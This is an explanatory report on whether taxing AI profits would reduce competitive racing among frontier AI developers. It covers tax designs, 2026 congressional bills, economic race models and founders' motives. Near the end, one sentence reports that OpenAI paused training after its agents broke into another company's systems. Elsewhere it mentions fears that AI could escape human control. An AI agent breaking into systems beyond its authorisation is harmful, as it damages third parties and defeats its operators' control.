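# Whether taxing AI profits would slow dangerous racing between developers

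## What the claim says and which taxes it could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), Meta and xAI. China has several more, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many people inside and outside these companies worry that competition makes each of them move faster and less carefully than it would on its own. Some of those people propose a tax. They think developers hurry because the reward for being first is enormous, so taxing part of that reward would give developers less reason to hurry.

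That sounds like a single step, but there are four, and each depends on the one before:

1. A tax on AI profits lowers what a developer can expect to keep if it leads.
2. With less to win, developers put less effort into arriving first.
3. With less effort, AI development slows down.
4. Slower development is safer.

Any one of these links can fail even if the others hold. The tax may not reduce the reward, because the company books its profits in another country or because its founders want something other than money. A developer may face a smaller reward and spend just as much as before, because half of a very large profit is still worth pursuing. One company may cut back while a rival or a government makes up the difference. And development may slow without getting any safer, for instance if the first thing a poorer developer cuts is its safety team. If each of the four links has a 70%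 chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 24% chance. The 70% is just an illustration of how a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

In this report, racing means going faster than you would choose to if your rivals had to keep to the same pace. Suppose two newspapers have the same scandal. Each editor would take another day to check it if the other paper had to wait too, but neither has to wait, so both publish tonight. An editor who would publish tonight even without a competitor is not racing.

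A developer skimps on safety when it leaves out tests, research or precautions to finish sooner. A newspaper does the same when it publishes a story without making the last phone call to the source. Racing and skimping often go together, but an editor can race by putting ten reporters on the story and still make the call. So a tax might do some good without slowing anybody down, if developers with less profit at stake took more precautions and still released their systems just as soon.

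The prize is what a developer gains by leading, beyond what it would have anyway. For a newspaper competing to break a story, the prize is the extra readers and the reputation for having had the story first. Regular subscribers don't count, because they pay either way. A tax on the paper's profits takes some of the money the extra readers bring in but doesn't reduce the reputation.

### Who has profits to tax

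Several leading AI developers would currently owe nothing under a profit tax because they make no profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper for a policy research group at Vanderbilt University, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Their funding comes largely from investors, including some larger technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn a great deal from AI infrastructure and from products that bring AI to users, and they can fund much of their AI work from earnings. They also pay little tax on those earnings. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21%.

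A tax on this year's AI profits would therefore collect nothing from three of the developers at the center of the supposed race. The profits they are competing for lie in the future, so a tax can affect the race now only through expectations. Investors deciding today whether to put in money would have to believe that the tax will still exist when the profits arrive, at a rate high enough to matter. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a commentary for the Tax Policy Center in Washington, expect that any real revenue from a windfall tax on AI companies could be years away.

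Alphabet and Meta present nearly the opposite problem. They have large profits now, but most of the money comes from advertising, and much of it would presumably keep coming for some time whether or not the company leads in AI. That part isn't the prize as defined above, so a tax on all of Alphabet's profit would fall heavily on income that has little to do with arriving first.

### One firm under three taxes

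"Taxing AI profits" can mean quite different things, and the differences matter for the chain. The examples here use a firm that spends 40 building an AI system and earns 100 from it, for a profit of 60. The tax rate is 50% in every case, which is high but keeps the arithmetic easy.

A proportional profit tax takes the same share of every unit of profit, large or small. The firm pays 30 and keeps 30.

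A windfall tax is an extra tax on profit above a threshold. If a firm makes a profit of 60, the threshold is 20 and the rate is 50%, the firm pays 20 and keeps 40, leaving aside ordinary corporate tax. If its profit were only 20, it would owe no windfall tax. This version best fits the worry about racing because it applies only to enormous profits. A windfall clause is a voluntary alternative in which a firm promises in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits.

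A cash-flow tax applies to money when the firm spends or receives it. The firm deducts all its spending immediately, and the government covers the same share of the firm's losses as it takes of its gains. In the year of building, the firm spends 40 and earns nothing, so the government pays it 20. When the 100 arrives, the firm pays 50 in tax and ends up with 30, the same as under the proportional tax.

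So far there is little to choose between the proportional tax and the cash-flow tax. But nobody knows in advance that an AI system will earn 100. If it flops and earns nothing, the results come apart:

| Tax, at a rate of 50% | Result if the system earns 100 | Result if it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | +60 | −40 |
| Proportional profit tax | +30 | −40 |
| Windfall tax on profit above 20 | +40 | −40 |
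| Cash-flow tax | +30 | −20 |

Under the cash-flow tax, the government is in effect a silent partner that puts up half the money and takes half the proceeds. The firm's stake falls from 40 to 20 and its receipts fall from 100 to 50, so it still gets back two and a half times what it put in, as it would with no tax. The other two taxes take a share of the returns if the firm succeeds but leave it to bear the whole loss if it fails.

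The −40 for the proportional tax assumes a firm with no other income. Alphabet could deduct the lost 40 from its advertising profits and save 20 in tax, so for companies like it an ordinary profit tax already works much like a cash-flow tax. A failed startup has no other profits to deduct the loss from, so the same tax at the same rate can weigh more heavily on it than on a developer with a profitable business. American law brings the profit tax closer to a cash-flow tax, because companies can currently deduct the full cost of much data-center equipment immediately. Thomson Reuters describes proposals from Senators Wyden and Warner to end that treatment for data centers.

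### What the proposals of 2026 are for

Until recently, the debate about taxing AI was mostly academic and about robots. It reached Congress in 2026, and the sponsors have been fairly open about what they want the tax or its revenue to do.

The most radical proposal would take company shares instead of taxing profits. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. The bill's definition of AI business covers data centers, the chips inside them, advanced robotics, and models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like the one Norway built from its oil. In *Sanders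 Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders estimated that an annual payout of 5% of the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

The bill would roughly halve the financial part of the prize for existing shareholders without reducing the company's cash. Two provisions could still make development harder to fund. Whenever a covered company issued new shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund for free, which should make raising capital more expensive for developers that depend on it. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would also have to split them up, so the AI business could no longer draw as easily on profits from, say, search advertising. Sanders doesn't present either provision as a way to slow AI development.

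Sanders (2026), in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate speech on June 1, gave two other reasons: a public role in deciding the technology's future and a public share in its wealth. He also raised the fear that AI smarter than humans could escape human control. When he introduced the bill, he said, "The American people must have the ability to slow it down". That came closer to the racing claim than anything from other senators with AI tax proposals. But Sanders would slow AI through shareholder votes, not by reducing the profits developers compete for. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and fill seats on the companies' boards, with worker welfare, public safety and fair competition among its goals.

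Even as a way to slow racing, the voting power is limited. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in two or more competing AI companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. In a race, each developer would slow down if the others did, so the most useful vote would be the same vote in every company at once. A court might allow a joint safety rule, but a joint slowdown looks very much like the coordination the bill forbids.

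Senator Elizabeth Warren would use more familiar taxes. In her May 27 op-ed, *Warren for TIME* (2026), she called for higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a stronger minimum tax on billion-dollar corporations, a wealth tax, and an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. The revenue would fund health care, education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. She would use regulation, not taxes, to protect against AI's "worst-case harms". She wrote that the energy tax would let families recoup some of the gains "while America continues to stay competitive in the AI race", so a tax that slowed American developers would conflict with her stated aim.

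The closest proposal in Congress to a windfall tax is part of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced on September 24. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the bill would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use, and the "excess profits" of AI firms. These three new taxes would pay for training and paid service jobs, help for small businesses, and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. O'Sullivan's *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Kelly told the Senate the United States "has to be" at the forefront of technology. In the same speech, he quoted industry talk that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade" to criticize the White House's resistance to regulation, but he argued for his tax on other grounds. So did his supporters in the endorsements Kelly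 published as *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), where union leaders and former officials talk about workers and fairness, and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, talks about winning the global AI competition.

All three senators want revenue or a public share for workers and households. One also wants the power to slow AI down, but none argues that developers would race less if they stood to earn less. The narrower bills follow the same pattern. Rep. Greg Casar, for example, would tax tokens, the units of data that a model processes, to pay for public jobs.

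Policy researchers discuss a wider range of reasons for taxing AI. Ramzanali lists 34 options without recommending any of them, and a windfall profits tax is number 23. The purposes he gives for taxing AI include making companies pay their fair share, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking concentrated power. Discouraging speculative investment would probably slow some development, though the concern there is a bubble rather than a race. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates on the most profitable companies worldwide to protect countries' tax revenue and counter the concentration of profits. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the claim. They count "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI companies shift onto others, and they argue that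 a tax can correct a harm by putting a price on it. Their argument supports taxing hasty development, but profit may not be a good measure of haste, since a careful developer and a reckless one can earn the same.

In Congress, the people who say most plainly that a tax would slow AI down oppose such a tax. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." Rounds accepts that a tax would slow American developers, but thinks China would make up for the lost development.

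An AI tax could slow a race even if its sponsors never mentioned one, just as a cigarette tax passed to raise money still cuts smoking. But a tax's purpose does shape its design. Gordon and Patel argue that raising revenue and slowing AI are conflicting goals, because a tax that sharply reduces an activity also shrinks what there is to tax. They observe that a tax on a true windfall "leaves the investment behind it intact". The Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, recommends taxing profits on similar grounds, as a way to capture the gains from AI without hurting American competitiveness. For someone who wants a profit tax to slow a race, the merit these economists see in it is its main flaw. Kelly's fund would depend on AI companies earning high profits, so a Congress that paid unemployment benefits out of those profits would have a reason to keep them high.

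## The case that a smaller prize slows the race

Most people who argue that a smaller prize would slow the race are researchers and forum writers who worry about catastrophes from advanced AI. They came to the idea through a proposal about charity.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI firm could adopt a "windfall clause", under which shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above it would go to humanity as a whole. Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, liked the idea but doubted that company law allowed it. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalls looking into the question as an intern at the Future of Humanity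 Institute in 2018 and concluding that it wasn't a particularly hard case.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out the full proposal. A firm that signed the clause would owe nothing until its annual profit passed 0.1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. It would then give away 1% of its profit between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond that. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world product, so Apple would have owed nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 gives away about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

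O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to compensate people who lose their jobs, spread the wealth more widely, smooth the transition to advanced AI, and set a norm that AI should benefit everyone. Calming a race isn't on their list. They even reassure readers that the clause shouldn't do much to discourage innovation, since it applies only to profits that a firm is very unlikely to earn. But they add that some discouragement might be acceptable, because "unbridled incentives to innovate are not necessarily always good" when the public bears much of the harm. O'Keefe went a little further in the interview. He conceded that the clause would probably have some effect on the incentive to innovate, and said that "not all innovation towards AGI is strictly beneficial". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

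*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post, gives about the clearest short statement of the case, though it goes on to dispute it. The post describes calming the race as one of the main motives for the clause, which would work by "reducing the rewards to first place" and raising the rewards to second place, since the runner-up would share in the windfall. It then says this argument will probably fail if the clause mainly puts money and power in the hands of the winning firm's chief executive.

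*Capping AGI profits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments set a fixed limit on the profits a company can make from AGI, partly to share the wealth and partly "(hopefully) to disincentivize AGI development by profit-motivated actors". The idea follows the example of OpenAI, which in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to a nonprofit. The post presents the cap as easier to put in place than a windfall clause because it doesn't need the developers' agreement.

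That matters for racing because, as O'Keefe and colleagues worry, investors might prefer firms that hadn't signed the clause, which would leave the more public-spirited developers short of money. They suggest paying the windfall in shares instead of cash, so that signatories could still offer new investors a first claim on profits, but admit the problem might remain. A tax on every developer in a country avoids the problem within that country.

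These proposals respond to a complaint about commercial incentives. A firm deciding whether to release a system three months early counts all of the extra profit but only its own share of any damage, so it will sometimes hurry when everyone else would rather it didn't. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) cites work by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield on the legal and economic incentives that may lead AI firms to cut corners on costly safety standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield compare AI with several other industries and expect existing competition law to be too weak to fix the problem by itself. If profit makes firms hurry, taking some of it away is an obvious thing to try.

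### Why firms would spend less

Economists have a standard model for this, called a contest, in which everyone pays to compete and only the winner collects. If three equal firms compete for a prize of 900, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, a firm that spends 200 when the total is 600 wins one time in three.

Suppose two of the firms spend 200 each, and the third is deciding what to do:

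| Third firm spends | Its chance of winning | Expected winnings | Left after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 27% | 245 | 95 |
| 200 | 33% | 300 | 100 |
| 250 | 38% | 346 | 96 |

Its best choice is also 200. The other two firms face the same calculation, so once all three spend 200, no firm can do better by changing only its own spending. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

The same reasoning works for any number of firms. One more unit of spending raises a firm's chance of winning by the other firms' spending divided by the square of all firms' combined spending. The firm keeps spending more until that increase, multiplied by the prize V, equals the one extra unit spent. When n equal firms all do this, each spends (n − 1)V/n². With three firms and a prize of 900, each spends 2 × 900/9, or 200.

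The firms would be better off if they all spent less. If each spent only 20, each would still win a third of the time and would have 280 left on average instead of 100. Each would accept a slower pace if the others had to keep to it too, so they are racing by the definition used earlier.

If the government taxes the winner at 30% and no firm can deduct its spending, the winner keeps 630. If a firm's two rivals kept spending 200 each, its best response would be to cut its own spending to about 102. But the rivals also cut back, so each unit of spending adds more to a firm's chance of winning, and the three firms settle at 2 × 630/9, or 140 each. Total spending falls from 600 to 420. With more firms, the total would be higher, but the tax would still cut it by 30% because spending in this contest is always proportional to the prize.

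A tax therefore slows the race only as much as it shrinks the prize, and the windfall clause as drafted shrinks it very little. A firm whose profit came to 1% of world product would give up less than 1% of that profit, so firms competing for it would cut their spending by less than 1%. Even for the $5 trillion profit in 2060, they would cut it by only about a tenth. O'Keefe and colleagues are probably right that their clause would preserve most of the incentive to innovate.

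A cap is a much stronger tool because it is the only one of these measures that stops spending from growing with the prize. If the government let the winner keep at most 450, each firm would spend 100, even if the prize turned out to be worth 9,000. With a prize that large, untaxed firms would spend 2,000 each, and firms facing a 30% tax would spend 1,400. This difference matters because many people who worry about racing think the prize for AGI could be almost unlimited.

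All these figures are for spending. How much later AI would arrive depends on how much spending speeds up development, and the contest model leaves out both that effect and safety.

### Why they would take more care

A developer can also get ahead by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that choice, and much of the later theoretical work on AI races starts from it.

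Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number measuring how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

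Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures the winner–loser gap, the difference between a developer's payoff if it wins and its payoff if a rival wins.

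Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. To overtake it, the runner-up must set its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ, which is its chance of building an AI that works. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. This is the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the runner-up. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e. So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e while its lead is smaller than the enmity, and total safety once the lead is at least as large.

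With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The runner-up never wins in this version of the model, but the threat it poses makes the leader develop AI less safely. That threat is smaller when the runner-up minds losing less.

The lead won't always be 0.2, so Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides each team's capability. With two teams and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67% risk of disaster at an enmity of 1 and 42% at an enmity of 0.5. With five teams, the same reduction in enmity takes the risk from 83% to 67%. Lower enmity also helps when teams know less. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 67% to 56%, and if neither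 team knows even that, it falls from 50% to zero. (One of the paper's odder results is that the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.)

The paper doesn't mention taxes. It suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But a tax could reduce enmity too, if losing is so bad because of the money. Say a developer values winning at 100, a rival's win at 40 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 60/100, or 0.6, and a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.33. If a tax takes 30 from the winner and nothing from the loser, winning is worth 70 and losing is still worth 40. Enmity falls to 30/70, or about 0.43, and the leader's safety rises to 0.47. Even without a safety rule, the chance of disaster drops from 67% to 53%.

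Bova and colleagues modeled the windfall clause in a similar way. In their version, firms promise to give part of the prize to good causes, which brings the winner's and the loser's payoffs closer together, provided the firms value the causes. If every firm pledges half the prize to causes it values as much as its own profits, enmity halves. If enmity starts at 1 and the lead is 0.2, the winner's safety would double from 0.2 to 0.4.

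They also answer the objection that no firm would sign. In their model, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins, so nobody gives anything up while others hold out. Signing also benefits the firms by reducing the risk of a disaster, in which they would lose everything. For example, suppose two firms have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. Each wins half the time, and two thirds of the wins end in disaster, so each firm's expected payoff is only about 0.17. If both pledge the whole prize to causes they value half as much as their own success, neither has any reason to neglect safety, and each has a guaranteed payoff of 0.5. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from signing when the competition is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to back out after learning who was ahead.

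I would expect real firms to be harder to persuade than that. -

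## The case that developers race for power, mission and standing

In both the contest and the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a tax works by taking part of the winner's prize, which it can do only if the prize is money. Skeptics of the tax think developers also want at least four things that never appear as profit. Some want control over a technology that could decide who holds power. Some believe a careful or democratic developer must lead because otherwise somebody worse will. Some want the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases, to come sooner. And researchers want the standing that comes from doing the best work in their field.

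Much of what outsiders know about the private motives of AI founders comes from one lawsuit. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing the others of betraying the nonprofit mission. The case and OpenAI's replies to it made many private emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The two sides chose much of what became public, and the founders were often bargaining when they wrote. But they were writing to each other, years before anyone proposed taxing them.

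### What the founders wrote to each other

In 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over turning it into a company, and Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the job of chief executive. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final system, but that the negotiation had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about the chief executive's title, and how AGI connected to his political goals.

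These complaints have little to do with money. Sutskever and Brockman worried that one of their partners wanted power, and they thought the power would be worth having.

Musk's own emails are milder. A week earlier he had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected about 25% of the influence on a board of 16, which he called the least he would be comfortable with. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered before from not having it, that he talked about his children controlling AGI after him, and that he wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, so it had a strong motive to pick the moments that made him look worst. If its account is right, a profit tax would have reduced the money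 he wanted for Mars but not the control he wanted.

The second motive, keeping AI out of the wrong hands, is older than OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In the safety model's terms, Musk's enmity was high, because he cared a great deal who won, even though OpenAI was then a nonprofit he was funding.

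Not everyone put winning first. In January 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and added that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. But in the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and planned to grow the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He seems to have meant what he wrote about safety, but he also wanted to build the technology.

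Standing comes up mostly in emails about hiring. Musk wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months, good enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, and the first item was to have the best AI results each year. A leading lab attracts researchers who want to work where the best results are, and they keep it in the lead. Reaching the same result second earns much less admiration, so people who want admiration have a reason to hurry.

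Some researchers gave up money for standing or for the mission, and it's hard to tell which. Brockman's list of salaries from February 2016 records that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding team, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus some stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran. But two years later Brockman wrote that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay.

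The best private evidence for supporters of the tax comes from the same email in which Brockman and Sutskever accuse Musk of wanting absolute control. They admit letting "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They wrote that they hadn't pushed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough, though a few paragraphs earlier they had offered to give those shares up. They sincerely wanted something other than money but found that money had influenced them anyway, and a smaller payoff might have influenced them less.

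### What they say in public

When the case came to trial in 2026, the witnesses told much the same story about control, but now they were under oath and had a great deal to gain from it. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it and pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The American Bazaar quotes Altman as saying he was "extremely uncomfortable" with this, because the founders had started OpenAI partly so that no one person would control AGI. In TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), Brockman describes Musk storming out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

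KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. That ruling doesn't establish anyone's motives. Each side said it was motivated by the mission and the other by power or money. The testimony about Musk is more believable than most of these accounts because it matches what Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him in 2017, before there was a lawsuit to influence what they said.

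Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest public case for the second motive in three 2026 essays. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes his prediction in the January essay that the commercial race will "only continue to heat up", and his belief that "the only solution is legislation". A Quartz writer took the essay's thesis to be that the prize is too tempting to trust anyone in the race to slow it down. Amodei didn't propose making the prize smaller, though that reading seems to support doing so.

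In June, Amodei did suggest "taxes on relevant companies" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but as one way to fund a basic income if AI destroys a lot of jobs. For safety, he wants mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane. He expects AI to bring so much growth that sharing it will be harder than encouraging it, which suggests he doesn't think a tax would slow things down much. He also thinks it matters who wins the race, because intelligence brings such enormous returns in power that powerful AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy".

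In September Amodei asked for a slowdown, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he still defends building AI, arguing that a company that stays out either deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", and objects that Amodei asserts this more than he shows it. Bauschard points out that a lead in AI models doesn't by itself supply the factories, minerals and trained soldiers that a drone army needs. Bauschard may well be right, but Amodei has now built a company around this fear, and for the question of motive, whether he has it matters more than whether it is justified.

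The September essay is also the clearest statement of the third motive, the wish to get AI's benefits sooner. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that he feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago.

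Someone who wants cures sooner would hurry even without a rival, so by the definition used here that isn't racing. They should also be nearly as happy if a rival found the cure. A profit tax wouldn't change their wish for cures, and a common rule limiting everyone's speed would frustrate it. But Amodei is willing to wait. He thinks that if developers spent an extra year or two on safety research before AI becomes critically powerful, they could greatly reduce the risk. So the wish for cures doesn't seem to be what keeps Anthropic from slowing down on its own.

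### Slowing down only if the others do

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

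The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior people at Google DeepMind. It includes no request for companies to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, says they want to be able to pause later rather than to pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

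Amodei's September essay went further. He published it on a Saturday morning, and by evening the heads of three rival developers had endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed work.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first commits Anthropic to act alone. In that step, the company will give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. The second step limits speed, and it requires the other companies in democratic countries to take part, with some help from governments. The third step brings in authoritarian countries. Until then, Amodei writes, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

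These people come close to admitting that they are racing, since they are asking for a way to slow down that also binds their rivals. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The statement is much weaker evidence about why developers race. The firms in the contest want only money, and they too would be better off if they all spent less. A purely greedy firm would therefore sign a statement like this one, and so would a firm that feared what its rivals might do with AGI. Wanting a joint slowdown shows that position matters to developers, but not whether it matters for profit, power or the good of the world.

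A better test is whether a developer would let a rival it trusts get ahead. A developer that races only to keep AI out of worse hands should be willing to, but one that wants money or standing should not, because coming second brings little of either, whoever wins. By Amodei's own reasoning, American companies could slow down by as much as their lead over China without China passing them. Within that lead, fear of China gives Anthropic no reason to keep up with OpenAI, so Anthropic must either distrust OpenAI or want something else that comes with being ahead, such as money, influence or admiration.

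Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left the company a few days before the essay appeared because he wouldn't contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His statement is more convincing than a signature that requires no sacrifice, because he gave up his job over this.

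Critics outside the companies think the talk of pacing serves commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but finds that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. For instance, they would require competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public when Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their talk of pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their favor.

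The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", or building protection against competitors.

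The suspicion is reasonable because, in the contest, firms that agree to spend less on competing keep more of the prize, which is why such agreements raise antitrust concerns. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible thing to offer investors, but it means we can't infer from his support for a slowdown how much commercial advantage he would give up.

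Some evidence points the other way. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer after its agents broke into another company's systems. Companies can also delay selling shares for ordinary business reasons, so the delay doesn't prove much. The leaders probably have mixed motives, and a joint slowdown probably appeals to them partly because it would let them avoid finding out which motive is stronger.

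### A prize the tax doesn't reach

Anthropic's plans for going public show how a company can separate power from wealth. Fortune described them in October 2026 in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce that vote. The arrangement ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

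Suppose a founder has a $10 billion stake and plans to give away 80% of it. If a 30% profit tax cuts the company's value by 30%, the stake falls to $7 billion. The founder then gives away $5.6 billion instead of $8 billion and keeps $1.4 billion instead of $2 billion, so most of the loss falls on the causes the founder meant to support. The founders' share still carries 50.1% of the vote. If leading the industry makes Anthropic the most important company in the world, the tax does not make the people who control it any less important.

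The founders may want this structure to stop shareholders from pushing the company to cut corners, so it doesn't prove that they want power for its own sake. The trust, which they don't control through that share, also limits what they can do. A profit tax would take money without changing who holds the votes, whatever the founders' reasons. Sanders's bill does address voting power, since it would give the government shares and board seats.

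A profit tax shrinks the prize for leading by less when part of that prize isn't money. Suppose the prize is M + W, where M is the money and W is the value the developer puts on power or anything else a profit tax can't take. A tax at rate t takes tM, which is t × M/(M + W) as a share of the whole prize. If M and W are equal, a 30% tax cuts the prize by 15%.

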